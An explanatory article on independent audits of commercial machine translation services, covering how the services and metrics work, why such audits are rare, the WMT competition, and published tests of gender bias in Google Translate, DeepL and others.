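# Independent audits of commercial machine translation and other language services

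## What is an independent audit of a commercial translation service?

An independent audit of a commercial translation service is a systematic test of a product such as Google Translate or DeepL for faulty or harmful behaviour, carried out by people with no tie to the vendor. In a simple test, someone asks the service to translate "The doctor finished the shift and went home" into Spanish. The English doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but Spanish grammar normally requires a choice, so the service returns either *el doctor* (a man) or *la doctora* (a woman), unless its interface offers both. A single answer doesn't show a bias, since both translations are correct. Testing several hundred such sentences about doctors, nurses, engineers and cleaners can reveal that a service makes nearly all doctors men and nearly all nurses women.

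Such a pattern would reach many readers. Machine translation (MT), the translation of text or speech by software, is in everyday use. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, by Google vice president Yao (2026), reports that more than one billion people a month ask Google for translation help. They translate about one trillion words a month across Google Translate, Google Search, the camera tool Lens and the Android feature Circle to Search. Google Translate covers almost 250 languages, or more than 60,000 possible pairs. On the service's tenth anniversary, Google (2016) reported more than 500 million users and more than 100 billion words a day, or about three trillion a month. That is more words than in the 2026 report, so the company has presumably changed how it counts, and the figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

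Direct sales of machine translation, excluding general AI subscriptions, were small by comparison, at an estimated $1.4 billion in 2025, according to a BBC figure cited in Colliander's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (2026). Some people read machine translation without having asked for it. BetaKit's *As Google and Cohere expand multilingual AI offerings* reports that in 2023 Reddit began automatically translating users' posts into French, German, Spanish and other languages, with no expert review.

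### What sets an audit apart from other tests

Researchers audit many kinds of software, including search engines, advertising systems and, closer to translation, speech recognition and content moderation. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 such studies, defines an algorithm audit as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior". A system is public if it is used commercially or in a setting such as policing or education, and its behaviour is problematic if it causes harm or could. Bandy excluded 13 papers, including one that simulated hypothetical recommendation algorithms, because the systems they examined did not face the public. The definition does not specify who investigates, so an *outside audit* adds the condition that the investigators are independent of the vendor.

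That condition rules out most existing testing. In April 2026 DeepL, a German translation company, had people compare translations without knowing which system had produced them. According to DeepL's *FAQ Classic model sunset*, its newest model beat Google Translate, Microsoft's translator and the general models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while its older model lost to all but one of them. Blind human comparison is a respectable method and the result may well be right, but DeepL chose the texts, the languages and what to publish, and the FAQ lists no languages, sample sizes or margins of victory. Unlike an audit, a head-to-head comparison only ranks products by overall quality, and the winner can still fail badly for particular people or in particular languages. Vendors' staff know this. Isaac Caswell, an engineer at Google Translate, told BetaKit that nobody should use AI translation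 "without checking in any professional, high-stakes situations", but a warning of that kind includes no error rate.

Buyers also test translation services, usually for their own use. The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that has translated more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles with AI assistance, studied 119 of them across ten language pairs. Its editors changed 27 percent of the machine's text before publication. Colliander reports that three in four corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced, and that between 5 and 6 percent of the errors altered the meaning. The association published its findings, but a company that runs the same test before signing a contract has little reason to publish its results, which would describe only its own documents and workflow.

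Academic benchmarks are the closest thing to audits and the most easily confused with them. A benchmark is a fixed set of texts and a fixed scoring method that researchers use to compare models. For example, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025), Google's December 2025 announcement, supported its claim of "state-of-the-art" text translation with a footnote to WMT25, that year's round of an annual research competition in machine translation. A benchmark score measures a model under test conditions, whereas an audit tests the product that people use. That product also has an interface, filters, automatic language detection and default settings, and it may run a different model.

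Auditors collect data in a few standard ways, which Bandy catalogues. In direct querying, the researcher's program sends inputs to the service and stores the replies. Simulated users, or "sock puppets", are programs that pose as people, such as customers in a given country. Real users can also contribute by running tests on their own accounts and devices and reporting what they see. Direct querying suits translation well because the input and output are both text. The other two methods are worth the effort when a company serves different models to different people, as Google does.

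### What runs inside the services

Yao describes three generations of Google's translation technology. The 2006 system was statistical and used counts of how often words and short phrases occur. Google moved to neural networks in 2016 and now also uses Gemini, its family of large language models (LLMs).

A neural translation model converts the source sentence into numbers and then writes the translation piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, given the source and the words already written. Suppose that for the doctor sentence it gives *el* a probability of 75 percent and *la* 25 percent, because its training text contained more male doctors. If the service always chooses the more probable word, the doctor comes out male every time instead of three times in four, exaggerating the imbalance in the training text. An LLM also writes piece by piece,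 but it has learned from many kinds of text, while older translation models learned mainly from sentences paired with their translations. It also accepts instructions, so a customer can ask for a formal tone or a female doctor.

As of late 2026, large language models (LLMs) power DeepL, OpenAI's translation page, part of Google Translate, and an optional tier of Microsoft's service. Anyone testing these products needs to know which model they are testing, because the free website and the paid API (which lets software send text to the service and receive the result) often run on different models.

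Google Translate is the clearest example of a service where two people who paste in the same sentence on the same day may be using different technology. From 12 December 2025 its free app and website used Gemini for text, but only in the United States and India, and only between English and nearly 20 other languages, as Yao announced. Elsewhere the older model still translated text. An early form of the feature let some iPhone users choose between "Fast" and "Advanced", with "Advanced" available only for English with French or Spanish, according to Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations*. In mid-September 2026 石井 (2026), in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*, found a switch between an "advanced" and a "classic" model in the Android app in Japan, but no sign of Gemini on the Japanese website or in the iPhone app.

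Paying customers do not automatically get Google's newer, Gemini-based translation model. Google Cloud, the company's arm for business customers, sends API requests to its neural model by default. To use the Gemini-based model, which Google Cloud calls its highest-quality one, customers must name it in the request. An American using the free app can therefore receive a more advanced translation than a firm that pays for the API and keeps the default model.

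Microsoft's paid service, Azure Translator, follows the same pattern, using a neural model by default and offering an LLM such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as an option (Microsoft, 2026). The LLM lets the customer set tone and gender, but it requires a separate cloud resource and accepts at most 50 texts per request instead of 1,000. Microsoft charges for the LLM by the token (roughly, a fragment of a word) and for the neural model by the character. The sample code in Microsoft's *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026) translates a sentence about a doctor. The model doesn't have to infer the doctor's gender, because the sentence contains the word "she" and the code sets the gender to female. An auditor would remove the pronoun and the setting to see how the model handles gender without them.

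DeepL says it runs its translator on its own LLM, which it has specialised for translation. API customers can choose to prioritise speed or quality, and DeepL chooses the model. In early 2026, requests that prioritised speed or stated no preference still went to a "Classic" model more than two years old. DeepL scheduled that model to be replaced between 27 May and 15 June, and announced that from 30 June all web users would get the model used for API requests that prioritise quality.

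Amazon appears to have changed the least. AWS's *Amazon Translate Documentation* describes a neural translation service and mentions no LLM. OpenAI, a newcomer to dedicated translation products, launched ChatGPT Translate, a free web page, on 15 January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate with support for 25 languages* (2026) reported that the page advertised more than 50 languages but handled 25 at launch.

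An audit of an API may not describe what visitors to the vendor's website see. Findings need a more specific label than the product name, especially since vendors can change the model under that name without notice. Free and paid versions can also handle text differently. According to BetaKit, DeepL promised only its paying subscribers that it would delete their texts and not use them for training. If an auditor uses a free version on such terms, the test sentences may become training data, and a later good score on them would be weaker evidence of quality.

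### How people judge a translation

The traditional yardstick is a *reference translation*, which a professional translator produces from the same source. An *automatic metric* is a program that scores the machine's output, usually by comparison with the reference. The best-known one, BLEU, counts shared word sequences:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. BP is a penalty that lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference. If the reference is *La doctora terminó su turno y se fue a casa* and the output is *El doctor terminó su turno y se fue a casa*, then eight of ten words match, as do seven of nine pairs, six of eight triples and five of seven four-word sequences. The product of these shares is one third,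 and its fourth root is 0.76, a very high score on a scale from 0 to 1.

The output scores 0.76 whether or not it contains a real error. If the English left the doctor's gender open, the output was correct and lost points unfairly. If the English said that the doctor finished *her* shift, the output was wrong. Newer metrics such as COMET use neural networks trained on human ratings, and some versions need no reference translation. They track human opinion better than word counts do, but they still reduce a sentence to one number, which doesn't show whom a mistake would hurt.

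*Human error annotation* is slower than automatic metrics such as BLEU but far more informative. Bilingual annotators mark each faulty stretch of text, name the type of fault (an omission, say, or a wrong term) and grade its severity. In a common weighting, a major error counts as much as five minor ones. The most severe grade is a *critical error*, a mistranslation that could cause serious harm if a reader acted on it. Colliander reports that Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, has seen an AI translation turn the Greek letter μ, for "micro", into "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. BLEU would count this as one wrong word in an otherwise good text.

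To test a question such as the doctor's gender, auditors write a *challenge set*, a collection of sentences that each test one specific behaviour. Scoring can be very simple because only one feature of the output counts, in this case whether the service writes *doctor* or *doctora*. Auditors often use *paired tests*, in which two sentences differ in a single feature, for example "The doctor said he was tired" and "The doctor said she was tired". If a service gets the first right and the second wrong, the pronoun is the only difference in the input that could account for it. An average over ordinary text cannot isolate a cause in this way. However, a challenge set about gender gives no information about dosages, and a high failure rate on sentences built to be difficult does not show how often everyday users encounter the fault.

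### What an auditor can see

All the tests so far need only *black-box access*, which lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs but see nothing else. *White-box access* extends to the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it has learned) and its activations (the values it computes while it works). With it, an auditor could read the 75 and 25 percent behind *el doctor* directly instead of inferring a lean from hundreds of outputs. *Outside-the-box access* means access to information about the system, such as training data, documentation, logs and the vendor's internal test results. An auditor could count the male and female doctors in the training data, and could use the logs to find out how often real users send sentences of that kind, which the auditor cannot learn by querying the system.

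Outsiders who test commercial translation generally have black-box access, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn from it. Some forms of black-box access also provide more information than others. According to DeepL's developer documentation, an API customer who states a goal receives the translation and a field identifying the kind of model that produced it. Visitors to the website receive only the translation.

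## How rare are these audits, and why?

Two systematic reviews of published algorithm audits include only one audit of translation between them. The true number is higher, because people who test machine translation usually call their work "evaluation", and the reviewers searched for auditing terms. Even so, auditors have studied search engines far more than translation services, and some of the usual explanations for this gap are much better than others.

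### What the two reviews counted

Bandy searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, in 2020. To match, a paper had to include "study", "experiment", "audit" or "analysis" in its title, abstract or keywords. It also had to contain a phrase such as "algorithmic bias" or "algorithmic fairness" in those fields, contain the words "algorithm audit" anywhere, or cite one of three influential papers on studying algorithms. The search returned 503 different papers. Bandy rejected 416 based on their titles and abstracts, added 36 from other sources, read the remaining 123 in full and kept 62.

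Of the 62 audits, 25 examined search engines and 12 examined advertising systems. Two dealt with language processing, but neither covered translation. One tested Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores online comments for toxicity, and the other looked at YouTube. Bandy noticed the gap and suggested that auditors of language software test the APIs that companies sell, as auditors of facial analysis had done.

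The review also sorts audits by the kind of problem they looked for. Discrimination and distortion (slanted search results, for instance) account for 50 of the 62. Only seven dealt with what Bandy calls "misjudgement", where a system gets something wrong, and all seven were about advertising or criminal justice. Many translation errors are misjudgements. A service that turns "micro" into "milli" can make a dose dangerous, but it discriminates against nobody, so the error falls outside what most of these audits looked for.

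Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reused the same search with some broader terms and extended it to the end of 2024. They screened 3,590 papers, read 280 in full and kept 176. They included only audits of systems that the public can use directly, which excluded 50 papers. This rule should not have excluded audits of machine translation, which anyone can try for free.

The number of audit papers in the review grew from fewer than five a year before 2017 to more than 30 in both 2023 and 2024. Of the papers reviewed, 78 were about search, 55 were about recommendation systems, and one was about translation. The translation paper is apparently a 2022 article by Anna Farkas and Renáta Németh on gender bias in machine translation, which appears in the review's reference list.

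The papers were as uneven in language as in subject. 132 focused on English, 15 on German and five on Chinese. None dealt with Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers. More than half had an author at an American institution. This imbalance leaves some countries poorly covered in research on search engines. It matters more for translation, because a researcher who works only in English can audit Google Search but can't judge a translation into Hindi.

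### Why the count misleads

In 2019 Gabriel Stanovsky, Noah Smith and Luke Zettlemoyer tested four commercial translation services for *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. The title contains neither "algorithmic bias" nor "audit". A search for auditing terms would find such a paper only if it used one of the right phrases elsewhere or cited one of the right works. This study and the one by Farkas and Németh both fit the definition of an audit, and both appeared well before the end of 2024. Since Urman and colleagues list only one translation study, their review must lack at least one of the two.

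Urman and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with generative AI. They found 13 audits of it but think the true number is probably higher, because people who evaluate these tools use other terms. To check whether they had missed audits by searching only in English, they also searched in five other European languages and in Mandarin, and found no empirical ones. This suggests that they missed little by searching in English, but they could still have missed evaluations that weren't described as audits.

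Other studies come from fields that describe such tests in their own ways. Marcelo Prates, Pedro Avelar and Luís Lamb called their 2018 test of Google Translate a "case study". In 2019 Elaine Khoong and colleagues, writing for doctors, described theirs as an assessment of Google Translate for hospital discharge instructions. Šuppa, Ridzik and colleagues compared translation systems in *skLEP* (2025) only because they needed one to build a benchmark of how well language models understand Slovak.

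The table lists these five studies, a selection from the period since 2018. "Public product" means the version open to any user or customer.

| Study | Year | Service | Languages | Subject | Route of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prates and colleagues | 2018 | Google Translate | 12 languages into English | Gender and occupations | API |
| Stanovsky and colleagues | 2019 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, SYSTRAN | English into 8 languages | Gender | Public product |
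| Khoong and colleagues | 2019 | Google Translate | English into Spanish and Chinese | Hospital discharge instructions | Public product |
| Farkas and Németh | 2022 | Google Translate | Hungarian into English | Gender and occupations | Public product |
| Šuppa and colleagues | 2025 | Google Translate, DeepL, GPT-4o | English into Slovak | General quality | Public product |

So one in 176 is too low, though it is hard to say by how much. A fair count would require searching the computational-linguistics and medical literature for product names alongside words such as "evaluation" and "accuracy". That search would certainly find more than five studies, but many would be like the Slovak one, which measured general quality without looking for harm.

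### What the yearly WMT competition covers

Researchers also test commercial translation every autumn at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006. The organisers of its main competition, or "shared task", release texts that should be new to the competing systems. Teams submit translations, and bilingual annotators judge them. The organisers also collect translations from commercial products themselves, so WMT appears to provide an annual test of the services people use.

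*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems, 36 from competing teams and 24 that the organisers added. It names the language models among the additions, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but identifies three online translation services only as ONLINE-B, ONLINE-G and ONLINE-W. The organisers give no reason for this except that it follows the practice of earlier years. Masking might discourage vendors from tuning a product to the contest or advertising a win, but that reason would apply equally to GPT-4.1.

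The results are nearly useless to someone choosing a service because the services are anonymous. Only ONLINE-B has an official rank, and its best was third to fourth place, for translation from English into Serbian. Automatic scoring apparently eliminated the other two services before human annotators saw their translations.

The latest edition met in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. In the call for participation (WMT, 2026), the organisers promised to collect translations from online services again, but didn't say whether they would name the services. They also planned to include fewer proprietary language models and, except in a few language pairs, to concentrate on open-weight ones, which anyone can download. They gave no reason for this change.

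In 2025 the competition covered about 30 language pairs, half of them with human judges, and the target languages included Bhojpuri and Maasai. The 2026 list had 23 pairs, with new languages such as Northern Sámi and Ligurian. But neither list includes translation into English, so a clinic in Manchester that uses a service to read a patient's message would find no results on how well the service does this.

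Medicine and law are also missing. Kocmi and colleagues mention both as possible subjects, along with patents. They say they chose news, social media, speech, literature and educational texts because annotators without specialist knowledge could judge them. This is sensible for a competition, but it excludes the texts in which a mistranslation is most likely to hurt someone.

Many of the entries aren't products. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a series of candidate translations for each passage. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the system picks the one with the most votes. Results for this system don't measure the quality of the translations people get from an app.

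The part of WMT closest to auditing is its test-suite subtask, which WMT (2026) listed for the eighth consecutive year. Researchers contribute challenge sets on any subject they choose, the competing systems translate them, and the organisers return the output for analysis. In 2025 contributors supplied 72,449 test segments, and several of their analyses dealt with specialist terminology and the choice of gender. Outsiders with a good challenge set can therefore have dozens of systems translate it without paying for access, but they could not link a fault in ONLINE-B to a named product.

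WMT isn't fully independent of vendors. Employees of Google, Microsoft and the AI company Cohere co-wrote the 2025 findings, and all three companies sponsored the 2026 edition. But the organisers publish the source texts, translations and human judgments from each round, so others can recheck their rankings.

### Do restricted access and cost explain the gap?

Difficulty of access probably does not explain why researchers audit translation less than search. Translation vendors' terms limit automated querying and some uses of the results, but search engines also restrict automated querying, and 67 of the 176 audits that Urman and colleagues reviewed still covered Google Search. The most common method, used in 87 papers, was to collect output automatically without simulating particular users. Translation vendors sell access by API, which probably makes their output easier to collect than search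 results.

Contracts could still deter some audits, though not nearly enough to explain a ratio of 78 to one. A university lawyer may object to scraping Google even though others have done it without trouble, and a clause restricting published comparisons would deter a study of four named vendors more than a study of one. Fear of such clauses might even be why WMT masks vendors' names, though the organisers don't say so.

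The price of querying explains even less about why audits are rare. Kocmi and colleagues published what it cost to run their main test set through 14 language models in every language direction. GPT-4.1 cost about $32 and Claude 4 about $60. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $251, largely because the organisers left on its "reasoning" mode, which makes a model write out intermediate steps that the customer pays for. The total was roughly $411. A challenge set of several hundred short sentences would cost far less.

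Price stopped the Slovak team from using DeepL in bulk, which an auditor has no need to do, but it didn't stop them from testing it. Šuppa and colleagues needed to translate three English datasets, so they tried five systems on 90 sentences and chose DeepL, which did best. But one of the datasets held about 400,000 pairs of sentences, and a commercial service would have been "prohibitively expensive" at that scale. For that one they used MADLAD-400-3B, an open model that had ranked fourth of the five, and kept the bill for all the datasets to around €100.

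Human judgment is the main expense. The four annotators in Slovakia were authors of the paper, and they had to rank and grade 450 translations. Even that sample was too small to show which of the top two systems was better. DeepL's average rank was 1.81 and GPT-4o's was 1.85, but individual ranks typically varied by more than a full place, so the order of the two could easily be due to chance. A larger sample would have settled the matter, but it would have taken many more hours from people fluent in both languages.

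WMT has sponsors and professional annotators but still lacks the resources for people to evaluate every system in full. For each language it translates into from English, the 2025 test set has about 37,000 words of news, fiction, speech and social media. GPT-4.1 can translate all of that into every target language for the price of a restaurant meal, but a person then has to check the translation against the 37,000 words for each language and each system. Kocmi and colleagues called full human evaluation infeasible and used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would judge. For 2026, the organisers planned to have people judge a sample from every system except the obviously broken ones.

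The 2025 results suggest that an audit cannot rely on automatic metrics alone. An entry called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower than the best systems. For Icelandic, Cohere's Command A model, acting as judge, scored the professional translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. Human annotators put the same translation alone in first place, 20 points ahead of the best machine. Kocmi and colleagues did not run this kind of automatic check on the human translations into Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody has established that the metrics work for those languages. Human judges are therefore most needed in audits of smaller languages, where they are probably also hardest to find.

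Translations are also harder to judge than search results, though access to the two is similar. Someone auditing English search results has to read only English, while someone auditing translations usually has to read two languages. This difficulty can't fully explain why audits are rare, though, because a program can score many tests of gender. That may be why three of the five studies in the table are about gender and only one is about medicine.

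### Attention, shelf life and careers

Audits of search engines are motivated partly by a public question that editors, politicians and funders all understand, which is whether Google tilts elections. Bandy notes that many of these audits cite an experiment in which 39 percent more people said they would vote for a candidate after seeing search rankings biased in that candidate's favour. Translation raises no comparable public question. Its failures are also harder to notice, because people reading a translation usually can't read the original.

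But attention doesn't reliably lead to audits. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software for predicting reoffending was biased against Black defendants. The report set off a large debate about how to define fairness, yet Bandy found just one later study that audited such software for discrimination. Popularity isn't enough either. Instagram appears in only two of the 176 audits in the later review, which suggests that a billion users a month wouldn't be enough to attract auditors to Google Translate.

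Results about translation go out of date quickly. An academic paper about DeepL's "Classic" model, submitted in spring 2026, could well have described a retired product by the time it was published. Test sets also go out of date. The 2025 WMT findings are subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", and the organisers used a program that predicts difficulty to pick harder texts.

However, search engines and recommendation systems also change all the time, and most of the more than 30 audits researchers publish each year are about them. The fact that results go out of date quickly is a reason to distrust old ones and repeat tests, but it only weakly explains why so few people run a first test. Rerunning an existing challenge set also takes little effort, at least where a program can do the scoring.

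Researchers may gain less from repeating someone else's test than from building a translation model. WMT requires each competing team to submit a paper about its system, so anyone who builds a model and enters it has a route to publication. The number of teams rose by about a third in 2025. The competition also has a track for smaller models whose weights entrants must release so that others can build on them. A test of a commercial service doesn't give others a model to build on, and nobody can reproduce the result once the vendor changes the model. This probably influences what doctoral students choose to work on, but the evidence is indirect, and the studies of gender show that journals and conferences will publish tests of commercial products.

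Companies that buy translation may test vendors and not publish the results. The Slovak researchers compared vendors on their own kind of text and picked one, much as a buyer would, and they published the comparison only because they had to justify their choice in a paper. A bank or a hospital has no such obligation. This explanation can't be checked, because nobody can count unpublished tests. It would explain the lack of reports from buyers, but not why academics, who want to publish, have written so few.

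A better explanation for that may be the division between two groups of researchers. Self-described auditors know how to investigate a company from outside, but three-quarters of their work is about English. Machine translation specialists know the languages and have the test sets, but many of them also work for the vendors or organise competitions with them, and their field rewards building a better system more than documenting the faults of someone else's. An outside audit of Google Translate in Hindi needs both the auditors' independence and the translation specialists' skills, and neither group has much professional reason to recruit from the other.

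## What have tests of gender in commercial translation found?

When a text leaves a person's gender open, commercial translation services usually translate the person as male. Some do this even when the text identifies the person as a woman. Outside researchers have reported this pattern repeatedly since 2018, though its size varies greatly with the service, the language and how it is measured.

Auditors need different tests for text that states a person's gender and text that leaves it open. If the text states the gender, a translation that contradicts it is a mistake, and auditors can count such mistakes. If the text leaves gender open, auditors first have to decide what a fair set of translations would look like.

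### What would an unbiased service write?

Hungarian has one pronoun, *ő*, for both "he" and "she", so a service that translates *ő egy mérnök* ("he or she is an engineer") into English normally has to pick one. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018) tested Google Translate with sentences like this. The researchers put 1,019 job titles from US labour statistics into the same short sentence in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Turkish, Japanese and Swahili, and used the API to translate the results into English. Of the translations, 59 percent had a male pronoun, 12 percent a female one and 16 percent a neutral one. In the rest, the researchers' program found no pronoun. For jobs in science, engineering and computing, the male share was 72 percent and the female share 4 percent. The results also varied greatly by source language, with female pronouns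 in 34 percent of the translations from Hungarian and none of those from Japanese.

Google's translations underrepresented women even relative to their share of these jobs. Prates and colleagues found that women made up 36 percent of the workers in the average occupation, but only 12 percent of the translations had a female pronoun. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 12 percent is a share of all translations, including those with a neutral pronoun or none. Among the translations with "he" or "she", 17 percent had "she", which is still less than half of 36 percent.

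However, a service that gives one fixed answer per job can't match the workforce. If women hold 60 percent of the posts in an occupation, the service must write "she" every time or "he" every time, and either answer misrepresents someone. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, the preprint of their 2022 article, therefore compared Google Translate with the best that such a service could do. Their "optimal translator" always writes the pronoun of the majority. In the example it writes "she" and misrepresents the 40 percent who are men, so its error, Eₒ, is 40. A service that writes "he" has an error, Eₜ, of 60. The bias score is

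B = (Eₜ − Eₒ) / Eₒ

which gives (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5 for "he" and 0 for "she". Google Translate wrote "he" for statisticians, 73 percent of whom are women in Hungary, and so scored (73 − 27) / 27 = 1.7.

Farkas and Németh collected Google's translations of 742 Hungarian job titles in April 2020. They checked the pronouns against the Hungarian census, US labour statistics, and a survey in which 1,000 Hungarians rated a selection of 100 jobs as masculine or feminine. The table shows how often the service wrote the wrong pronoun by each standard.

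| Baseline | All jobs | Jobs that should get "she" | Jobs that should get "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian census | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| US labour statistics | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarians' opinions | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

The service matched what Hungarians believe about jobs better than it matched who does them. The survey's shorter list of jobs may explain some of this, but the comparable census figure that Farkas and Németh give is 30 percent, still well above 20. By all three standards, the service was far more likely to wrongly write "he" than "she".

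The overall error rate ranged from 20 to 44 percent depending on the baseline, and none of the three baselines is obviously right. The optimal translator makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, and is rated perfect. It turns a majority of 60 percent into 100 percent, and many people would call that exaggeration the bias. The score for a wrong pronoun also rises steeply with the size of the majority, from 0.5 at 60 percent to 173, the highest in the study, at about 99.4 percent.

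*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) introduces a test set for translation out of Basque and still uses labour statistics as a baseline, comparing the results with official employment figures. It also tests whether masculine and feminine source texts are translated equally well into Basque. Employment figures are a reasonable standard for text about workers in general, but a poor one for a message about a particular engineer, whose gender doesn't depend on how many other engineers are men. The only safe translations of that message use a neutral pronoun or give both forms.

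Google began to offer both feminine and masculine translations for some short queries in December 2018, and by August 2020 it did so for Hungarian, but only for single sentences on the website. Farkas and Németh used Google's function for translating whole documents, which still gave one pronoun per sentence, so their figures don't describe what a visitor who typed in one sentence that August would have seen. They also noticed that capitalising the first letter or dropping the Hungarian article could change the pronoun, so readers can conclude little from the result for any single job.

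### How does WinoMT score a sentence?

An auditor can avoid the baseline question by using sentences that state the person's gender. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a challenge set of 3,888 English sentences, all but 240 of which do this. One example is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." Most readers take "her" to mean the doctor, so a Spanish translation should have *la doctora*. The set has almost equal numbers of men and women, and it balances stereotypical and unstereotypical roles, using US labour statistics to classify them.

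Each sentence has two labels, the word to check (here "doctor") and the correct gender (here female). The auditor sends the sentence to a service. If the translation begins *El doctor le pidió a la enfermera*, it makes the doctor a man and the nurse a woman.

The scoring program then finds the doctor in the Spanish using an alignment tool, which links the English "doctor" to the Spanish *doctor* based on which words tend to appear together across all the translated sentences. A second tool, which analyses Spanish grammar, examines that noun and its article. *El* is masculine, so the program records the doctor as male. Because the label is female, the sentence counts as an error.

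*Accuracy* is the share of sentences in which the recorded gender matches the label. A second score, the *gender gap*, compares the service's performance on men and on women. For each group it uses a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For women, recall is the share of women in the English who are still women in the translation, and precision is the share of women in the translation who were women in the English. Suppose a service translates sentences about 100 men and 100 women. It translates 90 of the men as male and 50 of the women as female, and gives everyone else the wrong gender. Its accuracy is 70 percent. For women, recall is 50/100 and precision is 50/60, so F1 is 0.625. For men, recall is 90/100 and precision is 90/140, so F1 is 0.75. The gender gap is 12.5 points.

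The *stereotype gap* is the difference between a system's performance on people in stereotypical roles, such as a female nurse, and on people in unstereotypical ones, such as the female doctor in the example.

### What did the services score?

Stanovsky and colleagues ran WinoMT on Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and a system from SYSTRAN, a specialist vendor, through their online APIs. The table gives each service's accuracy in percent. Amazon had no English-to-Ukrainian model.

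| Target language | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | SYSTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1 | 47.3 | 59.4 | 45.6 |
| French | 63.6 | 44.7 | 55.2 | 45.0 |
| Italian | 39.6 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 38.9 |
| Russian | 37.7 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 37.3 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4 | 41.3 | – | 28.9 |
| Hebrew | 53.7 | 48.1 | 50.5 | 46.6 |
| Arabic | 48.5 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| German | 59.4 | 74.1 | 62.4 | 48.6 |

A service that translated everyone as male would score about 47 percent, and 15 of the 31 results are lower. Scores can fall this low partly because the program sometimes fails to identify the gender of a word.

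Every service did better on stereotypical roles than on unstereotypical ones in every language. The largest stereotype gap was 47 points, for Amazon's translations into Hebrew. Microsoft's translations into German had the highest accuracy in the table but still had a stereotype gap of 30 points. Microsoft did equally well on men and women on average in German, a gender gap of zero, presumably because it turned male nurses into women about as often as it turned female doctors into men.

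Stanovsky and colleagues also added "pretty" before nouns referring to women and "handsome" before nouns referring to men. Google's accuracy rose from 53 to 64 percent in Spanish and from 38 to 49 percent in Russian. In the original sentence "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen," Google translated "the baker" as the masculine *el panadero*, but "she" as *ella*. When the sentence had "the pretty baker", it wrote *la panadera bonita*. So the model could produce the feminine form, but it did so here only when a stereotyped adjective was added, even though "she" already identified the baker as a woman.

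The scoring program makes mistakes of its own. To check it, the researchers had two native speakers label a sample of 100 translations for each system and language. The program agreed with the speakers 87 percent of the time on average, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (90 percent). But its errors vary systematically with the language. Written Hebrew normally spells the male and female words for "baker" identically, and the French and Italian article *l'* doesn't show gender. This makes comparisons between languages riskier than comparisons between services in the same language.

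The test sentences are a bigger problem. Each mentions two people and uses a pronoun for one of them, and the translator has to work out which. Ordinary writing seldom poses this puzzle so starkly. Stanovsky and colleagues warn that such artificial sentences may introduce biases of their own.

### Do natural sentences show the same fault?

Piazzolla, Savoldi and Bentivogli (2023) used sentences from TED talks in *Good, but not always Fair*. Their test set, MuST-SHE, has about 1,000 English sentences for each target language (Spanish, French and Italian), along with human translations. On 4 November 2022, they sent the sentences to the APIs of Google Translate, DeepL and ModernMT, a service that grew out of an EU-funded project.

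MuST-SHE lists each gendered word in the human translation along with its wrong-gender form, such as *contento* and *contenta* for "glad". A program looks for either form in the service's output. *Coverage* is the share of words it finds, and accuracy is the share of those with the right gender.

All three services did fairly well when the sentence had a clue to the person's gender, such as "she". The gap between masculine and feminine accuracy was at most about 12 percentage points, and DeepL had no gap in Spanish. When speakers talked about themselves and the text gave no clue, the services got most feminine words wrong. Google got 9 percent of feminine words right in Italian, but 95 percent of masculine words right in French. DeepL did best on feminine words, with 20 percent right in French, 26 percent in Spanish and 37 percent in Italian. When a woman said "As a scientist, I have access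 to high-tech equipment", all three services used the masculine *scienziato* in Italian.

The figure of 9 percent shows how consistently the service defaults to the masculine, since a service that picked at random would get about half of each group right. It is not an error rate in the usual sense. The text given to Google did not indicate that the scientist was a woman, so *scienziato* was a correct translation of it.

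*Test Suites Task* (2023) reports the same pattern for 11 systems that translated from English into German at that year's WMT competition. When the sentence contained a clue to the person's gender, the systems were about equally accurate for men and women. When it didn't, feminine accuracy fell as low as 10.5 percent. ONLINE-M, one of the anonymous online services, was the most accurate system overall, at 80 percent.

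These results suggest that WinoMT overstates how often a service ignores a clear statement of gender in everyday text. They also show that general translation quality is a poor guide to gender accuracy. In Spanish, Google had a higher BLEU score than DeepL (46.2 against 44.7 on a scale of 100) but lower gender accuracy (73.4 against 76.3 percent).

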